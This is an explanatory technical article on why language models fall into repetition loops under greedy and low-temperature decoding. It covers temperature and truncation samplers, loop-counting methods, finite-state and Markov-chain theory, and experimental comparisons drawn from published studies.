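# Repetition loops and degenerate text in language models under greedy and low-temperature decoding

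## What a repetition loop is and how a model comes to write one

A repetition loop is a stretch of text in which a language model repeats the same words, or the same thought in other words, usually until it reaches a length limit. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) includes an example from GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with about 770 million parameters. The model was given the opening of an invented news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Its continuation begins like a news report, describing a study published in a scientific journal by researchers from the "Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México". The university's name reappears and then repeats with only a slash between copies. The printed excerpt contains the full name six times and ends partway through a seventh.

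The first two mentions are part of a sentence, though an odd one. From the third mention on, the text is only the name and the slash. Falling into a loop (loop entry) and staying in it (loop persistence) can have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with the other.

Holtzman and colleagues use the word "degeneration" when a model that predicts ordinary text well produces output that is "bland, incoherent, or gets stuck in repetitive loops." This section is about the loops, which are one form of degeneration.

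### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A logit can be any real number, so the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The model's probabilities for the next token are called the learned distribution.

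A procedure outside the network, called the sampler or decoding rule, picks one token from the distribution. The program appends that token to the text and passes the longer text back to the network. This repeats until the sampler picks a special end-of-text token or the output reaches its length limit.

A language model predicts each token from the prompt and the tokens it has already generated. When a phrase repeats, its probability tends to rise with each repeat, an effect known as self-reinforcement. The basic generation cycle has no step that checks whether the text is making progress.

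Most samplers have a setting called temperature, which divides every logit before softmax. With u_i for the logit of token i and t for the temperature, the probability of token i is

p(i) = exp(u_i / t) / Σ_j exp(u_j / t)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the text so far ends in "researchers from the" and the vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 the division changes nothing: the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, they add up to 11.11, and the top token gets 7.39 / 11.11, or 0.665. At temperature 0.5 the logits double to 4, 2 and 0, the exponentials become 54.60, 7.39 and 1, and the top token's share rises to 0.867. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software substitutes the limit that the numbers approach as t shrinks, which gives everything to the top token.

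| Token | Logit | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 | 1 |
| Institute | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 | 0 |
| Museum | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 | 0 |

Any positive temperature keeps the tokens' ranking by probability the same but changes how often the sampler picks a token other than the most likely one, and the effect adds up over a long text. If the same odds came up at twenty steps in a row, the sampler would take the top token every time in about 3 runs out of 10,000 at temperature 1, about 6 runs out of 100 at temperature 0.5, and every run at temperature 0. Temperatures above 1 make the top token less likely. In a four-word example in *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the top word's probability falls from 0.44 at temperature 1 to 0.27 at temperature 10, almost level with the other three.

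### Greedy decoding and beam search

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which is the same as decoding at temperature 0. It is deterministic, so the same model given the same text produces the same continuation every time. Jurafsky and Martin slightly overstate the case when they write that people do not use it with large language models in practice, because the resulting text is generic and often repetitive. Hugging Face's *Text generation strategies*, a guide to a popular software library, gives greedy decoding as the default for models that come without settings of their own. The guide says it works well for many tasks with short outputs but can become highly repetitive in longer ones. In one of its examples, the small model DistilGPT2 is given the prompt "I look forward to", completes the sentence, and then emits line breaks until it reaches the length limit.

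Beam search keeps several candidate continuations at each step, extends them all, and finally outputs the one with the highest combined probability. It can therefore find a good sequence that starts with an unlikely token, which greedy decoding would discard. Jurafsky and Martin recommend it for tasks like machine translation, where the source text leaves little freedom about what to write.

The unicorn story could have continued in many ways, and the university loop came from a beam search that kept 32 candidates, so a decoding rule that looks only one step ahead cannot fully explain loops. The looping text had the highest probability under the model of all the candidates that survived to the end of the search. When Holtzman and colleagues widened the search to 64 candidates or more, it favored stopping immediately after the prompt, with both GPT-2 Large and the larger GPT-2 XL.

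### Verbatim, soft and semantic loops

The university's name is a verbatim loop, in which the same token sequence repeats exactly. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, formally describe such a loop as a prefix (whatever text came before) followed by n complete copies of a unit of L tokens. The unit may be a single line break or a whole paragraph. Their description takes the loop as given and doesn't cover how the first copies arose. At each position in the unit, they examine the probabilities of the loop's next token and its strongest rival.

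Loops don't always repeat text exactly. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked the Gemma 4 models for long factual lists, such as the episodes of a television series or the 88 official constellations. Some outputs ended in verbatim loops, which they call tight loops. For example, one model kept writing "S1E6: The Detail ... no." while trying to recall an episode of *The Wire*. Other outputs kept the form of a list but stopped supplying new content. The smallest model in the family listed 47 constellations mostly correctly, then gave Volans for every entry from 48 to 88. A search for exact copies of a line would miss this kind of loop, called a soft loop, because the number changes each time. The researchers sampled these lists at temperature 0.7, so loops also occur outside greedy decoding.

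In a semantic loop, the model repeats the same content in different words. Such loops are common in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, ran the small model OpenThinker-3 1.5B on problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, under greedy decoding. One problem involves pairing twelve letters into six two-letter words, with the letters of each word in alphabetical order. The model counted the possible pairings correctly, then derived several times that each word is a sorted pair, which was given in the problem. In another run, on a question about divisibility by 22, it made a mistake, reached a contradiction, then started again and repeated the whole argument with the same mistake. At longer output limits, Lazaridis and colleagues saw something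 similar in the two larger Gemma models, which could write thousands of tokens rephrasing one uncertain fact. They call this doom looping.

An output can change from one type to another. The letter-pairing run later collapsed into a single sentence that the model repeated to the end. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, found the same order of events when they grouped the sentences of a looping output by the network's internal state. The groups began to recur in a cycle while the sentences still differed, and exact repetition came afterwards. A detector that checks only for identical strings will therefore place the start of such a loop too late.

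Bland text is different from a loop because it can still move from one point to the next, as a product description full of stock phrases may do. A loop can also consist of something unusual, like a star list that keeps repeating "Volans". Some exact repetition is appropriate. For example, Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, tested prompts that call for refrains, recurring labels or word-for-word copying, and a rule against all repetition would spoil the answers to those.

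The word "loop" also has a mostly unrelated use in software. An agent is a program that calls a language model, carries out any tool request in the output, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, looked for agent programs in which this cycle can continue with no effective bound. In one of them, the program starts another round whenever the model's output contains a request for a web search. It appends the request to the message history and sends the longer history back to the model, with no limit on rounds or time. Their analysis tool flagged 74 suspected faults in 6,549 code repositories, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. The model may write new text on every round of such a loop, and a line of code that sets a limit fixes it. A text loop happens inside a single call to the model, where there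 is normally a token limit, which is often the only thing that ends the loop. The two can occur together when a model keeps writing the same search request and the program keeps running the search.

### How researchers count loops

Published loop rates vary widely, partly because researchers define loops differently. Holtzman and colleagues generated texts of at most 200 tokens and counted a loop when a phrase of two or more tokens occurred at least three times in a row at the end. Pipis and colleagues count a response as looping if a 30-token sequence appears in it at least 20 times. A 30-token passage repeated end to end would need to fill 600 tokens to qualify, three times the length of Holtzman's longest texts. The university loop as printed easily meets Holtzman's definition but not Pipis's.

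Lazaridis and colleagues count an output as a verbatim loop if a unit of 5 to 40 tokens occurs at least three times at the end, and as a soft loop if at least four consecutive lines are identical, ignoring list numbers, capitalization and stray spaces. They also checked their detector against human judgement on 81 outputs, which few of these studies do. Human readers judged about 88% of the outputs it flagged to be loops (its precision), and it caught about 82% of the loops they found (its recall). Errors of that size matter little when comparing a model that loops in half its outputs with one that almost never loops, but they matter a good deal when the difference is a few percentage points.

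Only some definitions require a loop to persist. *LoopGuard* (2026), which proposes a way of interrupting loops, counts a run only if its text has low diversity, shrinks unusually far under ordinary file compression and continues almost to the limit of 2,500 tokens. This excludes any loop that the model leaves after a few hundred tokens. Chen and Wang report both the total number of loops and the number that reach the length limit, and the proportion that reach it can change with the sampler. In one set of 1,800 outputs, 150 of the 167 loops ran to the limit, while a modified sampler produced 34 loops on the same tasks and none of them reached it.

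Weidmann and colleagues report a suffix-extension rate, the share of generation steps at which the new token extends a sequence that occurred earlier in the text. If a text contains "the number of stranded whales" and later repeats "the number of stranded", then adding "whales" counts as such a step (taking each word as one token). Without any remedy, the rate across their three main models was 0.124 when the earlier match had to be at least four tokens long and 0.069 when it had to be at least eight, so the choice of threshold nearly halves the figure for the same outputs. A rate of 0.124 does not mean that 12% of the outputs looped, because the measure includes some legitimate repetition and a few very long loops could produce the same average as many short repeats.

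None of the string-matching rules would reliably catch a semantic loop that keeps changing its wording.

Even if studies counted loops by the same rule, their loop rates would still depend on the tasks and settings they chose. Duan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on that larger model's output), on the 2025 AIME and found loops in 6.67% of cases. The same model looped in 62% of cases on LoopBench, their own set of 700 long calculations and recursive puzzles chosen to provoke loops. The 32-billion-parameter version looped in 6.67% of Duan and colleagues' AIME cases, under what they call a balanced decoding setting, and in 37% of the AIME responses that Pipis and colleagues sampled at low temperature. Both figures are valid, but loop rates are safe to compare only within one study, where the counting rule, tasks and length limit stay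 the same. Most of the evidence in the following sections comes from comparisons of that kind.

### Where the failure might lie

The sampler may cause repetition loops. Hugging Face points out that changing the decoding strategy leaves the model's trained parameters as they are, so we can test this by changing only the decoding rule and seeing whether the loops go away. But the sampler can only pick from the network's learned distribution. If that distribution puts nearly all its probability on another copy of the phrase, the distribution itself may be the cause, and researchers disagree about how it arises. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, sets out the two main accounts. One traces loops to repetition in the training text, and the other to copying mechanisms inside the trained network. These are compatible, since training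 data can shape the mechanisms.

Readers often explain a loop by the character the text seems to portray, which with chatbots is usually a helpful assistant. Someone who sees "The Detail ... no." repeated for pages may well conclude that this character doubts the answer and cannot let it go. That explanation places the failure in the character rather than in the sampler or the learned distribution. It holds only if changing the character alters when loops start or stop in a way that the decoding rule and the preceding text do not account for.

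## What mathematics predicts about loops

### Why greedy decoding must stop or repeat

A model's context window is the limited stretch of tokens it can read at once. GPT-2-small's window holds 1,024 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,257. Suppose a program keeps generating after the window is full by dropping the oldest token each time it adds a new one. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this step as a fixed shift of the window plus one new token. Under greedy decoding, the contents of the window also determine the new token, so every full window has exactly one successor.

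Because there are finitely many possible windows, a run that never produces the end-of-text token must eventually return to an earlier window, and from then on it repeats everything that followed the first visit. Pakniyat (2026) proves this in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics...*, assuming a fixed rule for breaking ties. The proof also requires the computation to give the same result every time, so a rounding difference that swaps two nearly tied tokens would break it. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that greedy decoding is deterministic only if the weights, prompt, settings and numerical environment all stay fixed.

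Pakniyat's proof shows only that the period of a loop is no longer than the number of possible windows, which is about 10^4814 for GPT-2-small. That is too weak to support Pakniyat's conclusion that repetitive looping is "a direct consequence" of a deterministic rule acting on finitely many states. If the next token for each window were chosen at random and then fixed, a run would typically take around 10^2407 steps to revisit a window, roughly the square root of the number of windows, as in the birthday problem. A greedy decoder that correctly counted upwards would also satisfy the theorem, but nobody would ever see it repeat, because its window has room for numbers with hundreds of digits.

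The finite-state argument also requires a full window. Until the window fills, every step makes the context one token longer, so no context can occur twice. Holtzman and colleagues' texts were at most 200 tokens long, well inside GPT-2's window, so the argument doesn't apply to the many that looped. It does predict that some loops are permanent. If copies of a phrase fill the whole window and greedy decoding adds one more copy, the window has the same contents as before, and only something outside the model can end the loop.

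The mathematics fits more cleanly when a program feeds each output back to the model as its only input. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase a sentence, then rephrase the result, for 50 rounds. Under greedy decoding, most chains soon settled on one sentence or a short cycle. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue." Even here, finiteness doesn't explain why the cycle is so short. These loops also occur across separate calls to the model, not within one text.

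### One-word memory and high-inflow words

The finite-state argument predicts short loops when the memory is short. With a window of one token, GPT-2-small would have only 50,257 states, and if each token's successor were fixed at random, greedy decoding would typically return to an earlier token within about 280 steps. Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, start from a Markov chain, in which each word is drawn at random with probabilities that depend only on the previous word. They chose this model because real models are too complicated to analyze directly, and because the previous word often has the most influence on the next.

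Let B be a table in which the entry in row i and column j is the probability that word j follows word i, leaving out the end-of-sentence token. Multiplying the table by itself k times gives B^k, whose i-th diagonal entry is the chance of being back at word i after k steps. Fu and colleagues define the average repetition probability as

R = Σ_k tr(B^(2k)) / (ζn)^k

where k runs from 1 to infinity and tr adds up the diagonal entries. The vocabulary has n words and ζ is the share of nonzero entries in the table, so ζn is the average number of words that can follow a given word. The exponent is 2k because the text has to go round a k-word loop twice before it counts as a repetition. Under greedy decoding each word has one successor, so ζn is 1. Once the text can enter a cycle, the terms never die away and R becomes infinite.

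For other decoding rules, the theory gives upper bounds on R. One bound falls as the probabilities in the table become more even, which fits the observation that higher temperatures reduce repetition. It also suggests that, at the same temperature, nucleus sampling or top-k sampling (which keeps only the k most likely tokens) can make repetition worse, because both shift probability from unlikely words to likely ones. Another bound, which needs a further technical condition on the table, rises with a word's inflow, the sum of the probabilities with which all other words lead to it. The text can easily return to a word that many others lead to. Fu and colleagues blame these high-inflow words for repetition and say that the cause lies in human language itself.

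They tested the idea by merging pairs such as "involved in" into single vocabulary entries, which lowers the inflow. In a language model trained on Wikipedia text, repeated snippets made up a 0.917 share of the output under greedy decoding, 0.409 with temperature 0.75, and 0.286 with merged pairs and temperature sampling together. Human raters saw much less difference, giving average repetition scores (higher is better) of 3.34 for greedy decoding and 3.40 for merged pairs.

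The inflow bound is weaker evidence than it looks, since a high upper bound on repetition doesn't mean that repetition is high. Vera Zúñiga later found that the tokens that end up repeating do not have unusually high inflow compared with equally common tokens.

A bigger problem is extending the result from a model that remembers only one word to real language models. Fu and colleagues write a real model's table at each step as B plus an error, and assume that the errors are independent, average zero and have a variance below 1/n. Under these assumptions, the real repetition probability is likely to be close to the Markov value. But self-reinforcement raises the probabilities of the same word pairs on every round, so the errors are neither independent nor centered on zero. The Markov model leaves out this effect because its chance of repeating a loop is the same on every round.

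The theorem also requires ζn to be above 4, which excludes greedy decoding. As printed, it requires the squared probabilities of the transitions into a word to add up to less than 1. A word that follows twelve others, each with probability 0.3, breaks this condition, so the extension doesn't cover the high-inflow words that cause loops according to the theory. The Markov model still shows how sharp probabilities and frequent returns can produce loops, but it can't predict how long a real loop will last.

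### How long a loop lasts

Chen and Wang drop the one-word assumption and let each probability depend on the whole text so far. They can do this because, as long as a verbatim loop continues, the text at every later position is known, and so are the model's probabilities there. The chance of completing one more round, Q, is the product of the chances of the tokens in it. The chance of completing m more rounds is the product of the next m values of Q. If Q is the same on every round, the expected number of extra full rounds is Q + Q² + Q³ + ..., which equals Q / (1 − Q).

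Suppose each token in a loop has probability 0.9 and a single alternative has probability 0.1. The odds in favor of the loop are then 9 to 1 at every step. A temperature of t raises these odds to the power 1/t, which gives about 23 to 1 at temperature 0.7 and 81 to 1 at 0.5.

| Temperature | Chance of each loop token | Chance of another full round | Expected extra rounds | Chance of at least ten extra rounds |
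|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.00003 |
| 0.7 | 0.958 | 0.65 | 1.9 | 0.014 |
| 0.5 | 0.988 | 0.88 | 7.7 | 0.29 |
| 0 (greedy) | 1 | 1 | unlimited | 1 |

Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 makes this loop last about 14 times as long on average. A modest preference for the loop at each token is enough to produce this effect, because the model must pick the loop's next token ten times in a row to complete a round.

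Self-reinforcement can have the same effect at a fixed temperature. If each loop token's probability rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the expected number of extra rounds at temperature 1 rises from 0.54 to 9.5. At a probability of 0.999, it is 99. The table holds the probabilities constant, so it will usually underestimate how long a real loop lasts.

Nucleus (top-p) sampling can remove the rival token. Top-p 0.9 keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. In the example this is the loop token alone, so the loop never ends, just as under greedy decoding. Chen and Wang call such a position locked. At temperature 1, top-p 0.95 keeps both tokens and changes nothing. At temperature 0.7, the effect of top-p 0.95 depends on whether temperature or top-p is applied first. Hugging Face's library applies temperature first by default, which raises the loop token's probability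 to 0.958, so the position is locked. Llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, applies top-p first, so the rival stays in and the chance of another round is 0.65.

Even with every token available, a loop could in principle last forever. Chen and Wang prove that under plain sampling this has a positive probability exactly when the chances of leaving on each round add up to a finite total. For example, if the chance of leaving is 1/4 on one round, 1/9 on the next, then 1/16, and so on, half of all such loops never end. A sliding window rules out endless loops, because the chance of leaving stops shrinking once copies of the loop fill the window. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) proves more generally for this setting that the long-run behavior of the chain doesn't depend on the text it starts from.

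All these calculations take the loop as given. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) also account for the chance of entering one. They argue in *FOCUS & RePAIR* that the chance that repetition dominates a text is at most R × ρ^ℓ, where R is the chance of entering a loop (not Fu and colleagues' R), ρ is the highest chance of staying in it at any one step, and ℓ is the number of consecutive steps the loop needs. If ℓ is 100, lowering ρ from 0.99 to 0.98 cuts ρ^ℓ from 0.37 to 0.13, which reduces the bound more than halving R would. The bound doesn't account for texts that leave one loop and enter another, so it is better read as an approximation.

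Lee and colleagues also tried to stop loops from starting. They found where each loop began in the outputs of a Llama model, replaced its first two tokens with likely alternatives and let the model continue. The share of repetitive outputs under greedy decoding fell from 26.6% to 10.8%. Many loops therefore depend on one or two choices between similarly likely tokens near the start, which a formula for persistence can't predict.

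### Why the likeliest text is untypical

The university loop was the most likely continuation that the beam search found. Why would a good model of ordinary text assign its highest probability to text that no one would write?

A biased coin illustrates part of the answer. Suppose it lands heads with probability 0.6 and is flipped 100 times. The most likely single sequence is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times (1.5^40) more likely than any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails. But its probability is about 6.5 × 10^−23, so in practice it never occurs. There are about 1.4 × 10^28 sequences with exactly 60 heads, and together they have a probability of about 8%. The probability of getting between 50 and 70 heads is about 97%.

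Greedy decoding applied to this coin outputs "heads" forever, a verbatim loop one token long. Each flip is independent of the earlier ones, so such a loop doesn't require self-reinforcement.

Information theory describes the difference using information content, the negative logarithm of an outcome's probability. A flip of this coin carries 0.97 bits on average (its entropy), but each flip in a run of 100 heads carries only 0.74. A sequence is typical if its average information per symbol is close to the long-run average of the process that produces it. Long random samples are almost always typical, but the most likely sequence often isn't.

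The standard theorem assumes that a process is stationary, meaning it follows the same rules at every position, and ergodic, meaning its statistics can be estimated from a single long sample. Most language models satisfy neither condition, as Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*. One reason is that nothing can follow the end-of-text token. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) generalizes the theorem to text from language models, but the coin is only an analogy for these models.

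Human ratings support the analogy. Meister and colleagues collected ratings of stories and news summaries written by people or generated with several decoding rules. Texts whose information content was within one standard deviation of the model's average got higher ratings than the rest, and the worst-rated texts tended to carry too little information. Fewer than 5% of the texts carried too much, so the experiment mainly tests the effect of too little information.

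Low-information text isn't necessarily repetitive. In machine translation the most likely output is often an empty string, and Holtzman and colleagues' widest beam searches tended to stop immediately. Typicality therefore explains why maximizing probability produces poor text, but not why that text so often repeats. Repetition also requires the learned distribution to give repeated text a high probability, as it does when self-reinforcement makes each copy more likely than the one before.

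*Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a decoding rule. At each step, the rule computes the entropy of the next-token distribution and ranks the tokens by how close their information content is to it. It keeps the closest tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, then samples from them. Suppose one word has probability 0.4 and sixty others have 0.01 each. The entropy is 4.5 bits, the likely word carries 1.3 bits and each of the others carries 6.6. The rare words are closer to the entropy, so with a total of 0.2 the rule keeps twenty of them and drops the likeliest word.

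The rule might keep a text from drifting into a loop, but once the loop is strong, it can keep the text there. For the ten-token loop above, at temperature 1, the entropy is 0.47 bits. The loop token has a surprisal of 0.15 bits and the rival 3.3, so the loop token ranks first, and with a total of 0.2 the rule keeps only that token.

The measured benefit of locally typical sampling was modest. Stories that GPT-2 Large generated with it had a repetition score of 0.30 or 0.31, depending on the setting, compared with 0.28 for human text. Nucleus sampling scored 0.35 with top-p 0.9 but 0.30 with top-p 0.95, so raising the threshold closed most of its gap with human text.

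### Endless output from a model that would end

The end-of-text token can be fairly likely to appear at some point without being the most likely token at any one step. If it has a probability of 0.01 at every step, plain sampling produces it after 100 tokens on average, but greedy decoding never produces it as long as some other token is more probable at each step.

In *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) call a model consistent if it gives endless sequences a total probability of zero. A model is guaranteed to be consistent if its internal state stays within fixed bounds, as it does in networks with layer normalization, a step that rescales the state. The logits are then bounded too, so the end token's probability never falls below some ξ > 0. The chance of avoiding that token for t steps is at most (1 − ξ)^t,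 which shrinks to zero as t grows.

The same reasoning applies to any token that would break a loop. In a network like this, the chance of leaving a loop can shrink like 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 for a while, but it can't fall below some minimum above zero, so plain sampling eventually leaves every loop. That minimum may be so small, though, that the loop outlasts any practical length limit.

Greedy decoding, beam search, top-k and nucleus sampling are all incomplete, meaning that they exclude some tokens at every step (nucleus sampling does so only if the least likely token has a probability below 1 − p). Welleck and colleagues prove that for such rules there is a consistent model whose output never ends. They construct a small recurrent network whose logits are always negative for the end token and positive for every other token. The end token therefore always ranks last, so any rule that excludes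 at least the last-ranked token never selects it.

The theorem shows that some model can produce endless output. It doesn't show that a trained model will do so, or that the output would repeat, since an endless text could keep changing. For greedy decoding with a sliding window, however, the finite-state argument shows that any endless output must eventually become periodic.

Experiments suggest that trained models do sometimes fail to end their output. Welleck and colleagues trained two kinds of recurrent network on Wikipedia sentences and counted a continuation as non-terminating if it reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training sequence. Under greedy decoding, about 12% of continuations from the simpler network and about 1.5% from the other reached that limit. Under plain sampling, none did. For a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 model further trained on Wikipedia,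 37.9% of greedy continuations reached a lower limit of 500 tokens. Reaching 500 tokens is weak evidence of endless output, but the continuations in the original articles were much shorter.

One remedy is to keep the end token available at every step of top-k or nucleus sampling. Another is to redesign the model so that the end token's probability rises steadily until it ranks first. In GPT-2, the redesign cut the share of non-terminating outputs to zero but raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 20.9 to 27.3. Welleck and colleagues note that sampling with the end token kept in can still produce a repetitive cycle, but it guarantees that the cycle will end.

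## Experiments that change only the sampler

To test the sampler's role, researchers keep a model's trained weights and the prompts fixed, change the decoding rule and count the loops.

Once two sampling rules pick different tokens after the same prompt, the network receives different text and its probabilities differ from then on. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested*, measured how quickly this happens. They ran two common rules on Qwen3-1.7B with grade-school math problems and linked the random draws so that only a difference between the rules could make the outputs split. The outputs had split in 73% of cases by token 256 and in 93.5% by token 1,024. A loop rate measured by changing only the sampler therefore combines the rule's effect at each step with the effect of the text already generated.

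### Greedy decoding against sampling in GPT-2

Holtzman and colleagues ran the experiment that started this line of work. They prompted GPT-2 Large with up to 40 tokens from the start of web pages held out of its training data, and generated 5,000 continuations of at most 200 tokens with each decoding rule. A continuation counts as a loop here if it ends with three or more copies of a phrase.

| Decoding rule | Outputs ending in a loop | Perplexity of the output | Human-likeness (HUSE) |
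|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.66% | 1.50 | not scored |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 28.94% | 1.48 | not scored |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.48 | 0.08 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.78% | 6.88 | 0.19 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.66% | 10.25 | 0.79 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 | 0.97 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 0.28% | 13.82 | 0.94 |
| Plain sampling | 0.22% | 22.73 | 0.67 |
| Human text | 0.28% | 12.38 | not applicable |

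Greedy decoding looped in almost three quarters of its outputs, over 300 times the rate for plain sampling, which draws from the learned distribution without altering it. The weights and prompts were the same, so the decoding rule must have caused the gap. Small differences between the lowest rates could easily arise by chance. For example, 0.22% and 0.36% of 5,000 outputs are 11 and 18 loops.

Two rows of the table, both with k = 40, differ only in temperature. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 raised the loop rate from 0.78% to 8.86%, so random sampling can still produce loops fairly often. The table makes beam search look better than it is, because wider beams produced shorter texts, which have less room for three copies of a phrase.

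The perplexity column scores each output with the same model that generated it. A perplexity of 1.50 means that GPT-2 Large gave a typical token in the greedy outputs a probability of about two thirds. In human text the figure is about one in twelve, so people regularly use words to which the model gives a low probability. If GPT-2's distribution matched human writing exactly, plain sampling would produce text about as predictable as human text, but its outputs are a good deal less predictable. Holtzman and colleagues attribute this to the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together get too much probability. Sooner or later the sampler picks one, and the resulting odd text makes the next predictions worse. For example, when continuing a story about stranded whales, plain sampling produced a migration of "umidauda", apparently a kind of bird.

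For the last column, 20 people rated how typical each of 200 outputs per rule seemed. A classifier then used those ratings and the model's probabilities to distinguish human from machine text, and a score near 1 means that it mostly failed. Nucleus sampling scored highest, but the 0.97 is for a modified version. Rules that give most tokens a probability of zero score close to zero on this measure even when people like the text, so the researchers mixed in 10% of the full distribution for top-k and nucleus sampling. The table has no human-likeness score for greedy decoding or beam search, so the human evaluation compares only sampling methods, and the evidence against greedy decoding comes from the loop counts.

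Later work found similar differences. In *Penalty Decoding*, Zhu, Hao and Wang (2023) used GPT-2 XL to measure how often four-token sequences recurred with a higher average probability than at their previous occurrence. This happened for 37.8% of sequences under greedy decoding, 4.8% under top-k with k = 5, and 1.7% under nucleus sampling with p = 0.95. These percentages are of all sequences, including those that never recur, so the lower rates may reflect fewer repeats rather than a smaller rise in probability at each repeat. *SweCTRL-Mini* (2023), which introduces a Swedish model, reports that fully duplicated texts were extremely rare except at temperature 0, although short repeated phrases were common at other temperatures too.

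### Search errors and model errors

Greedy decoding may loop only because it fails to find a text that is both more probable and better. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, distinguishes two kinds of failure. A search error occurs when the decoder misses the most probable output, and a model error occurs when the model gives a worse output a higher probability than a better one.

Holtzman and colleagues argue that search errors do not explain degenerate text, because human text is much less probable per token than the text beam search finds. However, they could not check every possible continuation. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found the exact most probable output in translation, where the source sentence leaves fewer options. Each new token multiplies a partial translation's probability by a number below 1, so the probability can only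 fall as the translation grows. Once a partial translation is less probable than the best complete translation found so far, the search can drop it and all its continuations. Beam search supplies the first complete translation for this comparison.

Stahlberg and Byrne applied exact search, which finds the model's most probable translation, to 2,169 English sentences with a model that translates into German. Greedy decoding missed the most probable translation for 73.6% of the sentences, and beam search with 10 candidates missed it for 57.7%. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100, was 29.3 for greedy decoding, 30.3 for beam search and 2.1 for exact search. When Stahlberg and Byrne ruled out translations shorter than a quarter of the source sentence, exact search still tended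 to return very short ones.

Search errors had therefore kept some of the model's errors out of the translations. This undermines the idea that a better search for the most probable output would prevent degeneration, although the experiment didn't involve loops.

The term "model error" can mislead, though, because a model can give an absurd text the highest probability of any complete text while each of its next-token probabilities is only slightly off. Suppose a good 40-token translation has a probability of 0.7 at each token. Its total probability is then about one in 1.6 million, so an empty translation with a probability of one in a million would be more probable, even though plain sampling would almost never produce the empty one. This may help explain why the most probable translation was empty for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens.

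### Top-k, nucleus and min-p sampling

Truncation rules are meant to avoid both loops and gibberish by removing unlikely tokens and sampling from the rest. They all sort the vocabulary by probability but differ in where they cut the list.

Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the fewest most likely tokens whose total probability reaches p. Min-p, a newer rule, keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's.

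The sampler then divides the surviving probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1, and draws a token. The table shows how many tokens each rule keeps from three invented distributions.

| Next-token probabilities | Top-k, k = 3 | Nucleus, p = 0.9 | Min-p, fraction 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.24, 0.18, 0.12, 0.10, 0.06 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.92, 0.04, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.60, and forty tokens with 0.01 each | 3 | 31 | 1 |

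Top-k sampling keeps the same number of tokens whether probability is concentrated on a few or spread across many. A small k therefore discards good options when probability is spread out, and a large k admits bad ones when it is concentrated. Nucleus sampling and min-p both adjust the number of tokens they keep, but their results differ when one token is far more likely than each of many weak alternatives.

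Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) introduced min-p in *Turning Up the Heat* and recommended a cutoff of 0.05 to 0.1 times the top token's probability. They mainly claimed an advantage at high temperatures. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Mistral 7B at temperature 1.5 answered 18.4% correctly with min-p and 0.7% with nucleus sampling. At temperature 0.7, nucleus sampling was slightly ahead, with 36.1% against 35.2%. They also reported that human readers preferred min-p for both quality and diversity.

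Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalyzed the original paper's data and disagreed with its conclusions. The original paper had left out a third of the human scores, those for sampling without truncation. With these scores included and a correction for multiple tests, min-p was significantly better in only 1 of 12 comparisons. They also ran a sweep on GSM8K with nine model families and sizes, 31 temperatures and six settings for each truncation rule. When every sampler got the same amount of tuning, min-p was largely indistinguishable from the others. They acknowledge that min-p may help at high temperatures, but every sampler did worse there than at ordinary temperatures.

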